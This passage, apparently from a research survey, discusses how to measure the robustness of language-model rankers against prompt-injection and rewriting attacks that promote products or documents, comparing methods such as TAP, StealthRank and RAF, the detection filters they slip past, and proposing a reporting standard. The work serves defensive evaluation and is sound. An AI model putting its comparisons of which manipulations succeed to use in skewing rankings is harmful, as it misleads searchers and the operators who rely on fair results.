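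The effect of an edit also depends on how close together the candidates' scores are. In *Problems with Kendall's Tau*, Sanderson and Soboroff (2007) warned about a similar effect in an older use of τ, checking whether two test collections rank search systems in the same order. τ tends to be higher when the systems' scores cover a wide range, so a fixed threshold such as 0.9 is unreliable.

If two rankers order the same candidates, narrow score gaps are a weakness of the ranker that produces them, but if the candidates differ, the gaps may come from the queries. For example, Brittle-BERT's top-ten rate against MiniLM was 12.9% on the MS MARCO test queries and 42.1% on the 2019 TREC queries, with the same range of starting places and the same edit length. Score gaps may explain part of the difference, although the MS MARCO test set also contained unusually many difficult queries.

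The choice of test collection can matter more than the choice of model. Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Depending on the model, reordering the input brought 10% to 14% of films and 43% to 57% of books into the top five from outside it. A difference between one model's result on films and another's on books would therefore mostly reflect the test collections.

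### Ranking quality and repeatability

A ranker that ignores the text can score perfectly on stability, and Gemma-3-1B lost nothing under attack because it hardly worked beforehand. But clean relevance also affects comparisons between working rankers. These are the average results of the four prompt-injection attacks that Yin and colleagues ran on the 2019 web queries:

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B |
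|---|---|---|
| nDCG@10, clean | 0.550 | 0.622 |
| nDCG@10, attacked | 0.249 | 0.299 |
| Loss in points | 0.301 | 0.323 |
| Loss as a share of the clean score | 55% | 52% |

The larger model lost more points than the smaller one but a smaller percentage of its score, and it still gave searchers better results under attack. Reporting only the loss in points would make the smaller model look more robust.

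Relevance and stability don't trade off at a fixed rate, so no simple formula can adjust robustness scores for differences in relevance on unmanipulated input. In the film experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a T5 model that reads the list in both directions reached an nDCG@10 of 0.876, and reordering the list moved 5.7% of targets into the top five. Their main Llama model did worse on both measures, with an nDCG@10 of 0.829 and 12.0% of targets moved into the top five. Scoring films separately removed the effect of input order but lowered nDCG@10 to 0.763.

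In passage ranking, Frohmann and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 had a higher nDCG@10 than any model they had trained. But when they shuffled the input, the set of documents GPT-5.4 kept changed more than the set kept by the model they had trained for consistency. They also compared seven systems with nearly equal average nDCG@10. On 11 of 18 collections, the system with the best ranking quality was not the one whose selections changed least.

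To be meaningful, differences between models also have to be larger than the variation between runs. When *E-GEO* repeated some of its tests with other random seeds and sampling settings, the average gains changed by up to 0.17 places. Product descriptions rewritten by GPT-5 gained 0.87 places with DeepSeek as the ranker and 0.72 with Llama. The 0.15 difference is too small to show which ranker is easier to influence. Training also adds variation. When Zhang and colleagues trained their main model three times with different seeds, the results differed at least as much as those of different models.

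Noise also depends on the ranking format. In *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking*, the total variance of a model's judgements about a relevant document was 0.083 when it read documents in groups of two and 0.113 in groups of ten. Random sampling alone contributed about 0.06 in both cases. A baseline from clean reruns in one format therefore can't be used for another, even with the same model.

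### Attacks made for one model and tried on another

Researchers often develop an attack against one ranker and then try the same texts on others. This puts the first ranker at a disadvantage, because the texts were written for it. In tests by Xing and colleagues, for instance, the average rank of products promoted by RAF worsened from 3.37 on the model used to write the text to 5.76 on GPT-5.1.

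A weak attack can exaggerate the difference between two rankers. Bigdeli and colleagues took passages that MiniLM had ranked last, used MiniLM to guide edits to them, and tested the edited passages on ELECTRA as well. With PRADA's word substitutions, 74.3% of the passages rose on MiniLM and 34.4% on ELECTRA, which makes ELECTRA look much more robust. With AttChain, in which a language model rewrites the passage in several steps using the ranker's feedback, 99.8% rose on MiniLM and 97.7% on ELECTRA. Part of the gap under PRADA may also exist because ELECTRA had not necessarily ranked the same passages last.

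Changing the attack can even reverse the order of two rankers. In *E-GEO*, several language models received the same one-sentence request to improve a product description's rank. The table gives the average number of places gained over 2,000 products:

| Model that rewrote the description | GPT-5 as ranker | Gemini as ranker |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +0.41 | +0.13 |
| Claude | −0.20 | +0.45 |

GPT-5 was easier to influence than Gemini when GPT-5 wrote the rewrites, but Gemini was easier to influence when Claude wrote them. Both differences are several times larger than their standard errors. These were ordinary rewrites rather than attacks designed to deceive, but the same problem arises whenever two rankers are compared on a single fixed set of edited texts, because the result can depend on who wrote the edits.

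### A common protocol

Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-BENCH*, removed several of these differences by testing 15 ways of promoting a product or document under one protocol. Three methods optimise a string of tokens using the ranker's weights. Two use a language model to write a persuasive addition, and one of them, TAP, revises it using the ranker's feedback. The other ten rewrite the whole description in a fixed style without access to the ranker.

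The benchmark combines five datasets into 83 lists of seven to ten items. Each item serves once as the target, which gives 729 targets and removes the researchers' choice of starting place. The test of each edit works as follows:

1. Put the clean list into ten random orders and have the ranker sort each one, using the same prompt every time.
2. Take the median of the target's ten ranks. If the ranker omits the target from its answer, count it as one place below last.
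3. Replace the target's description with the edited version and repeat the test with the same ten orders.
4. Divide the change in median rank by the longest possible move.

If *L* is the number of items, the normalised rank gain is

$$\mathrm{NRG}=\frac{r_{clean}-r_{edited}}{L-1}$$

For a ranker that scores each item separately, the size of this gain equals KT divided by its ceiling. In a list of ten, a gain of 0.179 is about 1.6 places. Nimase and colleagues average the gains within each dataset and then across datasets, so that the largest dataset, with 399 targets, doesn't dominate the overall average.

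They tested four language-model rankers and BGE, a smaller reranker that scores each item separately. The table shows a selection of the methods:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Mistral-7B | GPT-4o-mini | BGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 0.179 | 0.160 | 0.187 | 0.096 | 0.129 |
| Rewrite combining several styles | 0.125 | 0.104 | 0.279 | 0.082 | 0.122 |
| Added quotations | 0.105 | 0.143 | 0.177 | 0.071 | −0.103 |
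| Added summary for an AI reader | 0.079 | 0.085 | 0.146 | 0.079 | 0.288 |
| One persuasive addition, no feedback | 0.053 | 0.063 | 0.064 | 0.053 | 0.135 |
| StealthRank (optimised tokens) | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.005 | 0.034 | 0.115 |
| RAF (optimised tokens) | 0.026 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.013 | 0.046 |

The order of the methods was similar for all four language models, with a Spearman correlation of 0.84 to 0.94 between any two of them. The correlation between BGE and the language models was only 0.17 to 0.59. For example, adding quotations raised the target's rank with every language model but lowered it with BGE. Adding a summary worked best with BGE, probably because the summary repeated the product type named in the query.

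The size of the gains varied much more across models. The rewrite that combined several styles gained more than three times as much with Mistral as with GPT-4o-mini. Still, under every method that gained at least 0.05 on Llama, Mistral was the easiest of the four language models to influence, and GPT-4o-mini was the hardest or tied for hardest. The order was not consistent under the weak token attacks. With StealthRank, GPT-4o-mini had the largest gain of the four and Mistral the smallest, though differences this small may be noise.

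GPT-4o-mini's advantage may also come partly from how the attacks were made, because TAP received feedback only from Llama. The token attacks were also optimised on Llama, but with a different prompt from the one used in the test. They might do better if the attacker knew the test prompt, so their low gains are not evidence that access to a model's weights is useless.

Nimase and colleagues also used the common protocol to measure how much a study's own evaluation software affects its scores. They scored texts from StealthRank's published software twice on Llama-3.1-8B. The average gain was 0.25 with StealthRank's evaluation script and 0.05 with the common protocol. On one dataset, it fell from 0.43 to 0.03. The two scripts differ in prompt format, query wording and number of input orders, and the experiment didn't test these separately. The fivefold difference in average gain, for the same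 texts and model, is larger than many published differences between rankers.

Even under a common protocol, the result depends on how scores are averaged and which datasets are used. Weighting each target equally, rather than each dataset, raises RAF's gain on Llama from 0.026 to 0.097 because RAF did well on the largest dataset. The order of methods also varied more between datasets than between language models, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.89.

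All four language models date from 2024, and the stable order may not extend to newer ones. *E-GEO* reports the average gains from seven rewriting models on five more recent rankers. Calculated from those figures, the Spearman correlation between the order of the rewriters on Gemini and on Llama 4 is 1.00, but between GPT-5 and Llama 4 it is only 0.11. Rewrites by Claude and Gemini were the two most successful on Llama 4, but on average they lowered the product's rank on GPT-5. Seven rewriters are a small sample, and *E-GEO* also prompted the rankers to name suspicious listings, which may have affected some rankers more than others.

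### Whether the order of defences is stable

The attacks in *GEO-BENCH* keep a stable order, so an attack that works well on one language model will probably be among the better ones on a similar model. This doesn't show that the best defence for one model is also the best for another, because a defence can depend on a ranker's architecture or training, and attackers can adapt to it.

Some of the benchmark's other results suggest that the order of defences depends on the attack. Nimase and colleagues compared two filters that each flagged about 6% of the original descriptions. One searches for promotional words. The other asks a language model whether the text tries to influence a ranking system. The table gives the gain on Llama-3.1-8B that remains after each filter restores the original text of the descriptions it flags:

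| Attack | No filter | Language-model judge | Keyword filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite combining several styles | 0.125 | 0.108 | 0.015 |
| TAP, written by Qwen2.5-14B | 0.177 | 0.136 | 0.095 |
| TAP, written by Llama-3.1-8B | 0.179 | 0.074 | 0.098 |
| Added quotations | 0.105 | 0.020 | 0.042 |
| Added statistics | 0.090 | 0.021 | 0.071 |

The keyword filter worked better against the first two attacks, and the judge worked better against the other three. For TAP, the result reversed when a different language model wrote the text. False alarms also varied between datasets. With its threshold set to flag 5% of original descriptions on four datasets, the judge flagged 43% of original descriptions on the fifth.

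Zhang and colleagues found a more stable order, but for a narrower problem. They compared defences against attacks that change only the input order. The figures are the percentages of targets that reordering brought into the top five from outside it:

| Defence | Films | Fashion | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 29.7 | 48.0 |
| Training for consistent scores across input orders | 0.7 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
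| Design that removes the effect of input order | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

The order is the same in all three domains. This is unsurprising because the last defence removes the input that this attacker manipulates. When an attacker edits the document's text instead, no defence can remove that input as completely, because the ranker has to use the text.

In May 2026, Yu and colleagues wrote that they knew of no earlier systematic test of a detection-based defence against several families of these attacks. Their experiments cover several attacks but don't establish how the defences compare across rankers. That would require testing every defence on every ranker, with attacks adapted to each combination. The TAP searches for *GEO-BENCH* took about 300 GPU hours, so repeating them for all 20 combinations of five defences and four rankers would take about 6,000 GPU hours.

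### A minimal reporting set

The following set of results is a proposal that follows from these obstacles, not an established standard. It would let readers check most of the differences that a single score conceals:

| Result to report | Reason |
|---|---|
| Rank boost, grouped by starting place | Targets near the bottom have more room to climb, and those near the top matter more to searchers |
| τ for the full list and τ without the target | The second value isolates disturbance among documents that nobody edited |
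| A top-weighted measure, such as RBO with its value of *p* | τ gives a swap in places 70 and 71 the same weight as a swap in places 1 and 2 |
| nDCG@10 for the clean and the attacked list | The clean score exposes rankers that are stable but poor, and the pair shows the harm to searchers |
| The same list measures for reruns without an attack | Differences smaller than the variation between runs are not evidence of an effect |
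| An attack adapted to each model, with the same number of trials | Transferred texts favour the models for which nobody wrote them |

A study also has to state the length of the list, the number of edited documents and the size of the edits. If attackers edit several documents, the τ used to isolate collateral disturbance has to exclude all of them. The rankers being compared should receive the same candidates, and each ranker's rank boosts should be measured from its own clean list.

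Studies of listwise language models need to report all six results, but some other studies can report fewer. If a ranker scores each document separately and always returns the same scores, a test that edits one document needs no reruns, and it can report that document's rank before and after the edit instead of τ and RBO.
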